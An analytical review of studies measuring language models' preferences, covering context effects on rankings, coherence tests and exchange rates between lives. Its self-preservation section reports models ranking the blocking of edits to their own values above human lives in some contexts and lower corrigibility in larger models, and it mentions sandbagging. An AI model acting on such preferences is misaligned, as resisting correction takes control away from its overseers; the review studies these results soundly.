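The models' written reasoning shows the same pattern. On the bare question they wrote formally, much as they did for school essays, and hedged more than in any other context, with words such as "perhaps" and "seems". They named a winner in the last third of the text on average, compared with around the middle for news articles. However, the bare question and news articles had nearly identical vocabulary and, for Llama, nearly identical North–South gaps. The bare question therefore resembles other formal writing, and a study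 that uses only the bare question has sampled only that end of the range. It should label its results "bare question", just as a study of Reddit posts would label its results "Reddit post".

### Why rank needs size

Trhlik and colleagues also had nine models write 2,500 texts each, on 100 topics from physics to sports, in the same five contexts. Automatic classifiers scored every text for six emotions and for the "Big Five" personality traits, such as openness and extraversion. The researchers subtracted from each score the score of a fixed GPT-5.2 text on the same topic. They then ranked the models on each trait within each context.

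To see whether the five rankings agreed, they used Kendall's W. With m contexts and n models, and no ties, it is

$$W = \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

where $R_i$ is the sum of model i's ranks over the contexts and $\bar{R}$ is the average of those sums. If every context gives the same ranking, the sums are far apart and W is 1. Unrelated rankings give 1/m on average, which is 0.2 for five contexts. The average over the 11 traits was 0.66, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.58 between the rankings in two contexts. Agreement was best for surprise (0.90) and worst for fear (0.36).

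The rankings changed across contexts because the models' scores were so close that tiny differences could reorder them, as Trhlik and colleagues note. The median score was only 0.3 percentage points away from the GPT-5.2 reference text, and the largest of the 495 averages was 8 points away. For extraversion, the entire range over all models and contexts was 0.3 points. More than a quarter of the averages could not be told apart from the reference text. Without these figures, 0.66 would suggest that models change character with the task.

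The study also splits the variation in these scores into three parts. On average, 40% comes from differences between models, 40% from contexts that raise or lower all models' scores together, and 20% from contexts that affect some models more than others. Only the last part can change a ranking. For fear, the contexts' shared effect on all models accounts for 72% of the variation, so the task strongly affects how fearful all the texts are. The part that can change a ranking accounts for another 20%, more than twice the 9% from lasting differences between models, which is why the rankings on fear agreed so poorly. Reports that compare models on a trait should publish this split. A study of outcomes should likewise print the utility gap next to every change of rank, since a move of five places can correspond to a gap too small to matter.

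### Who asks, and how

Developers have found similar shifts in their own models. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), which describes the model's pre-release tests, Anthropic reported how the model chose between two kinds of situation. In one, Anthropic makes a change the model had suggested for its own welfare, such as giving it a say in its training. In the other, the model does something minor but useful, such as saving a user several hours of work.

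The neutral version of the prompt simply asked which situation the model would prefer. Another began with "We are on the Anthropic model welfare team". A third added a note that models may undervalue their own welfare because of their training. These are the rates at which three models chose the welfare change:

| Model | Neutral | Welfare team | Note about training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59% | 83% | 91% |
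| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 45% | 57% |

(Anthropic gives 83% for Mythos Preview with the welfare team in one passage and 91% in another. The table follows the first, which fits the pattern of the other two models.)

The three models rank in the same order in every column, so the claim that Mythos Preview chooses welfare changes most often is robust within this set. Its 83% rate applies to only one prompt. Anthropic notes that the rates reflect both the model and the context of the question.

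The card also shows that a consistency check can't replace varying the context. Anthropic asked each question 30 times with different wordings and option orders, and Mythos Preview's answer differed from its majority answer only 8% of the time. Yet a sentence about the welfare team moved the result by 24 percentage points.

In a separate test, Mythos Preview chose between pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600. Its ranking of the tasks changed more under some framings than others. A casual rewording, a version in which other agents would do the leftover tasks, and versions that asked for the most enjoyable or most engaging task all gave correlations between 0.73 and 0.89. Asking for the most helpful task gave 0.48, which is not evidence of instability because it is a different question from "which would you like". A report should separate framings that change the question from those that change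 only the setting.

In an independent assessment, Eleos AI Research found that Mythos Preview's behavior depended on the setting. The model wrote upbeat corporate prose without protest when instructed to, but declined many of these tasks when told that the user didn't care whether they got done.

### Which contexts, and with what weights

Nobody knows the full range of contexts in which people use a model, so "60% of contexts" has no clear meaning. Trhlik and colleagues argue that further writing tasks would probably fall near or between the five they studied, but they did not test this, and they left out legal, medical and research texts.

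The objection holds for claims about contexts beyond those named. If x beats y in all five contexts of a study, and the researchers drew those contexts at random, the result is still compatible, at the 95% level, with y winning in up to 45% of all contexts. If the researchers picked the contexts by hand, even that calculation isn't justified. But a statement such as "x beats y in news articles and school essays, and loses in Reddit posts" doesn't require a defined population of contexts, because it covers only the ones it names. The objection also doesn't justify using the bare question instead, because that is a sample of one from the same unknown population.

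Averages raise a further problem, because someone has to choose the weights. In the invented table, equal weights put x ahead by 0.12. Suppose instead that Reddit posts get weight w and the other four contexts share the rest equally. Those four have an average gap of 0.275, so the overall gap is

$$0.275(1 - w) - 0.50w$$

This reaches zero at w ≈ 0.35. Anyone who gives Reddit posts more than about 35% of the weight will conclude that the model prefers y. Publishing this break-even point is more useful than defending equal weights, because readers can see which side of it their own use of the model falls on.

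Developers could weight contexts by how often they occur in real use. Anthropic took a similar approach to tasks, deriving 3,170 of its 3,600 from clusters of actual conversations. It added the other 430 on topics of special interest, including harmful requests. Those additions show the limitation of relying on use, which would give almost no weight to a rare context in which a bad preference does serious damage. For safety claims, the worst context is a better summary than the average, but it requires simultaneous intervals because researchers find it by searching through all the contexts.

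### Whose preference is it?

A model that picks a country in a Reddit post may be writing what it predicts Reddit users would say. If so, the shift in its answers between contexts reflects its assumptions about the audience, and its own preferences may not have changed. Trhlik and colleagues accept that their study can't distinguish this from a change in preferences, but reply that the answers depend on context either way.

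That reply is enough for predicting what the model will write, but not for supporting claims about "the model's values". The objection weakens those claims whichever context the answers come from. A bare question also has an audience, a user talking to an assistant, and Claude may have inferred from the sentence about the welfare team what the people asking hoped to hear. If audience effects disqualify the Reddit answers as evidence of values, we need a separate argument for counting the neutral answers.

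Some of the shifts are hard to explain by audience alone. Life expectancy is a matter of fact, and a vlogger's audience has no obvious reason to want a different answer than a teacher's audience does. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices on life expectancy differed significantly in six of ten comparisons between contexts. Poorer recall or looser reasoning in informal writing could produce this without any change in preferences.

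To help separate these explanations, researchers could also ask the model, outside any writing task, which of two outcomes Reddit users would prefer. If its choices in Reddit posts match these predictions even where the predictions contradict its answers to the bare question, it is probably expressing the preferences it attributes to its audience. If they don't match, that explanation becomes less likely. The report can then print the predictions next to the choices.

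### One number, and the cost of more

Readers will still want a single figure, and an average with its range leaves out little information when the contexts agree. When they disagree, the abstract can use a short form such as "x leads by 0.12 on average, from −0.50 in Reddit posts to 0.40 on a bare question", which shows that the preference reverses. The full table can go in an appendix or a data file.

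The amount of computation required is a more serious obstacle. Trhlik and colleagues count 510 outcomes in *Utility Engineering*'s list, which form 129,795 pairs. Collecting 20 votes per pair in each of five contexts would take about 13 million queries per model. With up to 768 tokens of reasoning per answer, that is up to 10 billion tokens. Trhlik and colleagues therefore cut the list to 50 outcomes, which reduced the number of queries to 122,500.

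Limiting replies to 20 tokens, as in the reruns without reasoning, would cut the maximum for the full list to about 260 million tokens, but it would also change what is being measured. Choosing pairs adaptively, with the default budget of Mazeika and colleagues, would need about 920,000 queries for all five contexts. But if the procedure picked different pairs in each context, some of the differences between contexts could come from the choice of pairs. Choosing the pairs once and using them in every context would prevent this.

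A study can test several contexts without extra queries by spreading its existing votes across them. Instead of collecting 20 votes per pair on a bare question, it could collect four votes per pair in each of five contexts. The standard errors within each context would be about 2.2 times as large, so many close pairs would stay unordered. But the study could still detect a reversal as large as the one in the invented table, which a study using only the bare question could not.

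## Which claims about the order of a model's values hold up

Several claims in *Utility Engineering* concern only the order in which a model ranks outcomes, not how strongly it prefers one to another. These claims should be easier to confirm than exchange rates, and researchers have now tested most of them on newer models and in new contexts.

### One coherent ranking

Mazeika and colleagues claimed that a single utility function describes the choices of large models, and that the fit improves as models grow. The claim about fit has replicated well. In Zhou and Ackerman's June 2026 replication, accuracy on held-out choices averaged 94.4%, with 98.6% for religions, 93.7% for animal species, 93.4% for countries and 92.1% for policies.

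The outcomes about religions, species and countries each combine a group with a number, such as 1,000 people from a named country saved from a terminal illness. A model that simply preferred larger numbers would be fairly predictable on these lists, however it ranked the groups. The policies don't involve numbers of lives, so the 92.1% for policies is probably the most informative of the four figures.

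None of these figures is evidence about other prompts, because the held-out choices come from the same prompt as the choices used for fitting. A test of stability has to compare utilities between prompts. For example, if a model always ranked four outcomes in the order P, Q, R, S under one prompt and S, R, Q, P under another, the utilities fitted to each prompt would predict held-out choices on that prompt perfectly but get every choice on the other prompt wrong.

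Mazeika and colleagues did this in 2025 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, with their translations, rewordings and software-engineering logs. They describe the correlations as strong but show them only as heat maps. The only correlation they give as a number in the text, above 0.99, is for changes in temperature.

The baseline was a set of randomly generated utilities, which is easy to beat. The outcomes range from a kayak to an asteroid impact, so any two sets of utilities that agree on the extremes will correlate strongly. The variations also left the task unchanged, so the checks support stability only under rewording, not across contexts.

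Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested coherence by varying the outcomes instead of the prompt:

1. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, varying a single property. This gave a "ladder" of seven steps. In an invented ladder about religious freedom, the bottom step might be a ban on all public worship and the top step full legal protection for every faith.
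2. They had GPT-5.5 check the order of the steps, and kept 100 ladders.
3. They asked each model to compare every step with 30 other statements, 20 times each, with the order of the options swapped half the time.
4. For each ladder and statement, they checked whether the share of votes for the ladder ever fell from one step to the next.

If a model prefers step 5 of a ladder to step 4, then step 5 should beat any other statement at least as often as step 4 does. Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of the curves passed this test. The average rises to 62.8% without the one base model, which had no chat training and scored 10.1%. Yet when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time.

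The 59.5% pass rate is less bad than it sounds, because a curve passes only if all six of its steps go up. If each step held independently with probability q, the curve would pass with probability q⁶, so a 59.5% pass rate needs a q of only about 92%. The test also ignores the size of a dip. Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so a model that answers without reasoning should give nearly the same answer all ten times in a given order. A tiny change in its leaning can then move the share of votes by half.

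Flat curves create the opposite problem, because they pass without showing that the model responds to the ladder at all. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves had a statistically significant trend. At least 22% of its curves therefore passed without one. The same problem affects the comparison of model sizes:

| Model | Curves that never fall, no reasoning | Curves that never fall, reasoning | Significant trend, no reasoning | Significant trend, reasoning |
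|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves coherence but that scale does not clearly improve it. Part of the gain from reasoning could come from flatter curves, since the share of curves with a significant trend fell each time. The finding on scale comes from a narrow range of models, whereas Mazeika and colleagues included models with as few as half a billion parameters, so coherence may improve with scale at first and then level off.

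The claim that a model's preferences are coherent therefore holds up for answers to one prompt, where a single ranking predicts about nine choices in ten. The preferences are less coherent on contested subjects. Without reasoning, the models passed the ladder test for 68% of curves about life and species, but only 38% of those about personal freedom. With reasoning, they passed for 89% and 39%.

### The broad order of outcomes

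When Trhlik and colleagues fitted utilities to 50 outcomes from six domains in each of their five contexts, the rankings from two contexts had an average Spearman correlation of 0.96. With n outcomes and no ties, this correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the number of places an outcome moves. Identical rankings give 1, and exactly reversed rankings give −1.

Despite this high average, 21.9% of the 2,500 tests comparing an outcome's rank in two contexts were significant after correction for multiple tests. For the average model, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. That share is high partly because each outcome was compared across ten pairs. The average shift was 2.5 places out of 50, and some of that is sampling noise, since two runs in the same context would also differ a little.

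An invented example with ten outcomes shows how both results can be true. Four of the outcomes are preventing a death in region K, L, M or N. These rank second to fifth, in that order, in a news article, and a Reddit post reverses their order.

| Outcome | Place in news article | Place in Reddit post | d² |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Death prevented in K | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Death prevented in L | 3 | 4 | 1 |
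| Death prevented in M | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Death prevented in N | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Six other outcomes | same | same | 0 |

The sum of d² is 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/990 = 0.88 for the whole list, but ρ is −1 within each of the four regions. Such reversals can affect the overall correlation even less in longer lists. If seven neighbouring outcomes out of 50 reversed their order, ρ for the whole list would still be 0.995.

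The real changes were less drastic and varied by domain. The correlations in this table compare only the outcomes within a domain, and all figures are averages over the five models:

| Domain | Mean shift in places | Significant tests | Correlation, average pair of contexts | Correlation, worst pair of contexts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| World events | 1.4 | 7% | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Money | 2.1 | 20% | 0.94 | 0.86 |
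| AI agency | 2.7 | 19% | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Self-preservation | 2.7 | 22% | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Human life | 2.9 | 24% | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Animals | 3.1 | 34% | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Trhlik and colleagues explain the pattern by objectivity, saying that context has more influence on questions with less factual grounding. The spacing of the utilities could also explain it. World events include nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, whose utilities are probably so far apart that a moderate shift can't reorder them. The outcomes about human life prevent one death or add one year of life in each of seven regions, so many of their utilities are probably close together. Comparing the shifts in utility as well as the ranks would help separate the two explanations.

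The models behind these averages also differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its order of human-life outcomes almost unchanged, with an average correlation of 0.98, while Qwen's correlation fell to 0.42 in its worst pair of contexts. Claude's order was least stable for money, mainly because it ranked outcomes involving debt higher when writing Reddit posts. For all models combined, pairs of contexts that included Reddit produced shifts 39% larger than other pairs.

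The broad order of a model's values holds up across contexts. A reader can trust that a model ranks a cure for Alzheimer's disease above a small debt in all five contexts, but can't rely on the order of two outcomes a few places apart unless the study gives results for each context.

### Self-preservation

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested whether models oppose changes to their values. A model got a low "corrigibility score" if it ranked futures with large reversals in its preferences below futures with small ones. Larger models got lower scores.

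Trhlik and colleagues did not repeat this test, but they included an outcome about preventing AI self-modification and compared its rank with that of preventing one death in each of seven world regions. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Context | Regions where preventing self-modification ranked higher |
|---|---:|
| Bare question | 0 of 7 |
| News article | 0 of 7 |
| Reddit post | 0 of 7 |
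| Vlog script | 2 of 7 |
| School essay | 6 of 7 |

A study that used only the bare question would have reported that Claude puts a human life first everywhere, while a study of school essays would have reported nearly the opposite. Counts like these don't show how large the utility gaps are, and some of the reversals may be between outcomes that are almost tied.

The meaning of the outcome also matters. "Preventing AI self-modification" could describe people stopping an AI from rewriting itself, which would be a safety measure. But it appears in the summary list of outcomes as "stop value-edit", under "Self", so it more likely describes an AI blocking a change to its own values.

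The order of outcomes within the self-preservation domain is less informative than their positions in the full list. Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen ranked these outcomes in the same order in every context, but the outcomes still moved by about 2.5 places on average in the list of 50. Their ranking against other goods therefore changed, and that is the ranking that matters for safety. The domain also appears to contain only four outcomes, so a single swap of neighbours lowers its correlation from 1 to 0.8.

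The format matters too, since Hung's forced choices and numerical ramp gave almost unrelated orderings of outcomes like these. Together, these results support narrow claims that name the model, the context and the question, but not a general claim that models value their own preservation above human lives. The school-essay result is a good reason to include more than the bare question in safety tests.

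### Similarity between models

Mazeika and colleagues claimed in 2025 that capable models converge, based on the cosine similarity between every two models' utilities. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about Zhou and Ackerman's experiments, also reports that preferences were "generally pretty similar across models", including some preferences that developers presumably did not intend.

Much of this similarity may come from preferences that almost any sensible ranking would include, such as the post's examples of saving more lives rather than fewer and preferring elephants to cockroaches. As in the ten-outcome example, two models that agree on such preferences can correlate strongly even if they disagree about everything in between.

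In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (September 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared 106 models with people. They sent each model 150,000 queries and scored the answers on ten values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, achievement and benevolence. They then placed the models in the same ten-dimensional space as about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey.

The models clustered at or beyond the edge of the human range. Most were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. This supports the claim that models resemble one another more than people do, although the study scored survey answers rather than fitting utilities to outcomes.

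It gives less support to the idea that capable models converge. The distance from the human average ranged from 0.54 to 1.51 among the 12 listed models that Zhang and colleagues class as closed, and from 0.41 to 1.15 among the ten open models, most of which are smaller. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro, the closed range would reach only 1.14.

Zhang and colleagues also note that most of the leading models resemble the same human type, which scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction and makes up about a tenth of the survey's respondents. Nine of the 12 closed models resemble this type, but six of those nine are GPT models. Of the other six closed models, three resemble it and three don't, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 differ from each other on this. Values also shifted between versions of the same model, between prompts that described different social pressures, and when the models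 reasoned first.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme similarity between models. The researchers turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions, with each option expressing a different Schwartz value, and counted how often ten models chose each value. Every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or higher, while pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

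Some of that contrast is noise, since each person answered about 107 of the questions and most models answered all 15,000 in five wordings. More importantly, the average profile of the 47 people also correlated at 0.99 with the models' average profile. The questions may partly explain why people and models from ten companies agree so closely. If the options that express benevolence tend to contain better advice than those that express power, nearly everyone will choose the benevolent options more often.

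Huang and colleagues find that models resemble the average person, whereas Zhang and colleagues place them outside the human range. Part of this difference comes from the statistics they use. A correlation compares only the pattern of the scores, while a distance also reflects how high they are overall. Huang and colleagues note that models gave higher absolute scores than people did.

Models share a broad order of values, but the evidence that they converge as they become more capable is mixed. Llama-3.3-70B and Claude have opposite North–South leanings, so one model's finer preferences can't be safely inferred from another's.

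### Acting on the ranking

Mazeika and colleagues also claimed that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions. They asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But the models were still being asked what they would choose, so this result doesn't show that utilities guide their behavior when nobody asks for a choice.

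Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, looked for such differences in five unnamed frontier models. They ranked each model's preferences by having it compare 72 possible donation recipients in pairs, then measured its behaviour towards the same recipients in separate conversations.

| Behaviour | Relation to the preference ranking |
|---|---|
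| Advising a user which of two recipients to donate to | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients | Correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred recipients, correlation of 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions to win money for a recipient | Two models slightly better for preferred recipients, one slightly worse, two unaffected |
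| Complex tasks carried out as an agent | No effect found |

The first result is less impressive than its correlation suggests, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are similar questions. The donation prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have led the model to use its own preference.

The refusals are better evidence, since the prompt contained no instruction to treat any recipient differently. A third factor could still explain the correlation. A model may rank a controversial organisation low and also avoid recommending it, without the ranking causing the refusal. The reasons given for refusing also changed with preference. For three of the models, 96–99% of refusals involving the most-preferred quarter of recipients included a statement that the choice was a personal decision, compared with 51–61% for the least-preferred quarter.

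The reading questions show why a correlation should be reported with an effect size. In the two models that did better for preferred recipients, preference and accuracy correlated at 0.55 and 0.64, but Slama and colleagues reported accuracy differences of under one percentage point. They were interested in sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) but did not measure it directly.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a preferred outcome works as an incentive. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. They told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models then judged which of the two texts was better, without seeing the outcomes.

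The version with the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage. Each combination had only 300 comparisons, and the margin of error is about nine percentage points after correcting for 28 tests, so the study could have missed a small effect in a single model. The overall interval is narrower and is consistent with only a slight average effect.

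The models could have written better essays, and the judges would have noticed. When Zhou and Ackerman instead added a plea for strong performance, that version won 76.8% of the time, with a clear advantage in 25 of 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" rather than "skilled" raised the win rate to 61.2%. Neither a larger utility gap between the two outcomes nor letting the models reason before writing made a difference.

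One result complicates the conclusion that outcomes don't motivate models. Texts written when winning would fund a plainly harmful cause beat texts written with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman chose these causes because developers had probably trained models to oppose them, not because of their place in the fitted rankings. Models may therefore respond to consequences they were trained to treat as harmful, but not to whether an outcome ranks 5th or 45th.

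Results from games are also mixed. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to models' answers to direct questions, then uses them to predict choices in the last round of a game, when there are no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would earn for itself. The size of the error for the partner's earnings and the environment depended on the game and the model.

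Stated and enacted values are weakly linked in people as well as in models. Huang and colleagues also gave their models and human participants a standard values questionnaire. Its results correlated with choices in the advice scenarios at 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people.

The claim that models act on their utilities therefore holds for advice, where a model recommends what it ranks highly, and probably for refusals. There is little evidence that it holds for effort or accuracy. A developer who wants to know whether a preference affects a particular kind of work has to measure that work directly.

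## Which claims about exchange rates between lives hold up

The ten-to-one figure combines two claims about GPT-4o. The first is that it prefers saving lives in Japan to saving the same number in the United States. The second is that it values saving a given number of lives in Japan as much as saving ten times as many in the United States. A ranking is enough to support the first claim. The second also depends on how steeply utility rises with the number of lives, and small errors in the utilities produce large errors in the exchange rate.

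### From utilities to lives

Mazeika and colleagues fit a curve for each good X, such as lives in one country:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Here b is the utility of a single unit, because ln 1 = 0, and a is the slope. Each doubling of N adds about 0.69a to the utility.

The exchange rate between X and Y comes from the numbers at which their utilities are equal. If both goods have the same slope a, then

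$$a \ln N_Y + b_Y = a \ln N_X + b_X \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{N_Y}{N_X} = \exp\left(\frac{b_X - b_Y}{a}\right)$$

If the slope is 0.5 and one life in X has a utility 1.15 higher than one life in Y, the exchange rate is exp(1.15/0.5), or about ten lives in Y for one in X.

The model's choices behind such a rate can be much less extreme than the rate itself. If the combined spread of the two draws is 1, a gap of 1.15 means the model picks X in 87% of comparisons between equal numbers of lives. With the same 87%, a slope of 1 gives a rate of about 3, and a slope of 0.25 gives a rate of about 100. An extreme rate can therefore come from a strong preference between countries or from a low sensitivity to the number of lives. A reader can't tell which unless the paper reports the gap and the slope separately.

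The shared slope is a simplification. Mazeika and colleagues fit a separate slope for each good, so the exchange rate changes with the number of lives. Suppose X has a slope of 0.5, Y has a slope of 0.4, and one life in X matches ten in Y. Then 100 lives in X match about 3,160 in Y, and the rate has gone from 10 to 1 to about 32 to 1. Anyone publishing a rate should state the number of lives it applies to.

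### Putting an interval on the rate

If the gap of 1.15 has a standard error of 0.3, its 95% interval is about 0.56 to 1.74. Dividing both ends by the slope and taking exponentials gives an exchange rate between 3 and 32. A standard error that would look modest when reported beside a utility therefore leaves the rate uncertain by a factor of about three in each direction. Narrowing this to a factor of 1.5 would require a standard error of about 0.1, which takes eight or nine times as much independent data.

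The slope is also an estimate. If its error is independent of the error in the gap D, the standard error of the logarithm of the rate r is roughly

$$\text{SE}(\ln r) \approx \frac{1}{a}\sqrt{\text{SE}(D)^2 + (\ln r)^2\,\text{SE}(a)^2}$$

A standard error of 0.05 on the slope widens the interval to about 2.8 to 35. The slope's contribution grows with ln r, so the most extreme rates are also the least certain. If the data can't rule out a slope of zero, the rate has no upper limit.

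A bootstrap can account for both errors at once. For each resample, the researcher refits the utilities and then the curves, and records the logarithm of the rate. The standard error from the curve fit alone is not enough, because the fitted utilities are not independent observations.

The bootstrap should also repeat the decision about which goods to keep. Mazeika and colleagues dropped a good if the mean squared error of its curve was above 0.05. A good can therefore pass even if its utilities typically differ from the curve by 0.22 (the square root of 0.05), which corresponds to a factor of about 1.6 in lives at a slope of 0.5. The rule also fails to exclude the most troublesome goods, whose utility hardly changes with N. A flat line fits them well, so the squared error is small, but the slope is near zero and the exchange rate can be enormous.

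Mazeika and colleagues state the ten-to-one rate without an interval, so the range of 3 to 32 is only an illustration. One of the researchers wrote in an online forum that repeated runs gave nearly identical exchange rates, which suggests that sampling noise is small. The researcher also recalled that utilities from adaptively chosen pairs correlated with utilities from all pairs at somewhere between 0.90 and 0.97. If the utilities have a standard deviation of 1, a correlation of 0.95 leaves a typical discrepancy of 0.31 for a single outcome, or a factor of 1.9 in lives at a slope of 0.5. Fitting a curve through several outcomes averages out part of this discrepancy.

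The critic in the same forum reran the experiment with the original prompt and got 6.2 American lives per Japanese life, and a rate of 5.9 for Christians and atheists. Both rates were roughly ten in the original analysis. The critic had read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly instead of counting sampled answers, but thought that this made little difference. The two analyses of the same question still differed by a factor of about 1.6.

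The critic also noticed that the fitted utility of $600,000 was sometimes higher than that of $800,000, and suggested building the logarithmic curve into the first fit, which would require far fewer parameters. The researcher regarded swaps between neighbouring amounts as ordinary noise and preferred to leave the utilities free, in order to check whether they follow a logarithm. Both approaches are reasonable, and running both would show how much the exchange rate depends on which one is used.

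### Spelling out who dies

To make the options mutually exclusive, the critic added the cost to each one. Where the original question offered 600 Christians or 500 Muslims saved from terminal illness, one option now had 600 Christians saved and 500 Muslims dying, and the other had 500 Muslims saved and 600 Christians dying. These are the rates for GPT-4o under both wordings:

| Exchange rate | Original wording | Deaths spelled out |
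|---|---:|---:|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

On a logarithmic scale, the new wording removed about 70% of the difference between Americans and Japanese and about 80% of the difference between Christians and atheists. A popular summary of the original result is that GPT-4o values a Nigerian life at about 20 American ones. In the rerun, the rate was about 12 American lives with the original wording and 2 with the new one.

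The rerun has no intervals either, and the critic wasn't sure that 1.4 was distinguishable from 1. A rate of 1.4 corresponds to a utility gap of only 0.17 at a slope of 0.5, so a standard error of 0.1 would be enough to put 1 inside the interval.

The rates may have shrunk because the new wording weakened the preference between groups, or because it made GPT-4o more sensitive to the number of deaths and so raised the slope. The rates alone don't show which. The slope would have to be about three and a half times as steep to account for the whole drop from 6.2 to 1.7, and anyone who has the fitted curves could quickly check whether it is.

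After testing GPT-4o-mini, the critic began to suspect that models read the options as separate pieces of news. When asked to choose between one Muslim saved from terminal illness and $30 for itself, the model picked the money with 68% probability, with the stated reason that the money would bring it a tangible benefit. When the options were reversed, it was almost certain to pick the life. When the prompt stated that the person would die if the model took the money, it picked the life more than 99.9% of the time in either order.

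The researcher could not reproduce the choice of $30 over a life and got the life more than 95% of the time. When the critic tried again, identical requests sometimes gave about 60% for the money and sometimes about 90% for the life, and the same split persisted over several calls in a row. This example doesn't directly undermine the exchange rates, because the sums of money ranked near the bottom in the full experiment, but it shows that a short burst of repeated calls can give a misleadingly consistent answer.

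### The researchers' reply

The researcher mainly replied that the two wordings describe different states of the world, so their utilities should not be identical. The researcher added that the sizes of the utilities were "quite robust" when the prompt specified that the people would otherwise die, and that letting the model reason first brought the exchange rates much closer to 1.

The argument about states of the world is a fair defence of the measurement, but it weakens the headline, because an exchange rate between two pieces of news does not measure willingness to trade lives. The critic's example was that news of an American being cured of malaria also reveals that an American caught it, which is unusual and may be a bad sign, so someone could prefer news of a cure in Nigeria without valuing Nigerian lives more. The researcher replied that people die of terminal illness everywhere,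 so hearing of such patients reveals little. This is plausible for this prompt, but nobody in the exchange tested it.

The robustness to "who would otherwise die" is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the phrase clarifies what happens to one group if nobody saves it but doesn't mention the group in the other option. The critic's rewording names both groups in both options, and it produced a large change.

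The researcher gave no figures for the effect of reasoning, so its size is unclear. One reader concluded that the unequal rates disappear in models that reason, but the researcher said only that they were "much closer to 1". The admission still matters for how people use the ten-to-one figure, because that figure describes single-letter answers, and a hospital or an army that asked a model to weigh lives would probably let it reason first.

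The claim that GPT-4o values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American also depends on how the model interpreted the word "you". Mazeika and colleagues measured wellbeing in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in full health, and described outcomes in which various people and AI systems received them. The outcome for GPT-4o itself was worded as years for "you". In a smaller test on GPT-4o-mini, the critic found that years for "you" had a much higher utility than years for "you" with a note that it meant an AI assistant. Years for an AI assistant in the third person ranked lower still. GPT-4o-mini may therefore have read "you" partly as a human being. The critic did not repeat the full experiment on GPT-4o, so the published claim is in doubt but not refuted.

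### Newer models

In October 2025, a blogger applied a similar method to newer models, again with people saved from terminal illness. The rates were often more extreme than GPT-4o's:

| Model | Exchange rate | Value |
|---|---|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | White lives per Black life | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | White lives per South Asian life | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | White lives per South Asian life | 17 |
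| GPT-5 | White lives per nonwhite life | 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Men's lives per woman's life | 4.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Men's lives per woman's life | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Skilled immigrants' lives per native-born American life | 4.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 gave results for race similar to those of GPT-5, which treated all groups except white people as nearly equal. Grok 4 Fast was the only model tested that was roughly even-handed across race and sex. The blogger believed that its developer, xAI, had done this on purpose. A simpler possible explanation is that Grok nearly always saves the larger number. This would give it a steep slope in the formula, and its rates would be close to 1 even if it had some preference between groups.

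None of these rates came with an uncertainty interval. Readers pointed out that the criticisms of the original wording would largely apply to the update too, since it kept the same kind of question. The results for race are unlikely to be random noise because they were similar across GPT-5, Gemini and DeepSeek, but a shared prompt could still inflate all of them.

In Claude Haiku 4.5's measured preferences, "undocumented immigrants" ranked first, at more than 40 times the value of native-born Americans, while "illegal aliens" ranked second from last. The two phrases refer to largely the same people, so a large part of what the method measured here must be the words' connotations.

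Two names for the same group should have an exchange rate of 1, so researchers could use any departure from 1 to measure how much the choice of name contributes. If "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" differ by a factor of 30, a factor of 10 between two other groups is weak evidence of how the model values people. One reader proposed similar comparisons, such as mothers and fathers in place of women and men.

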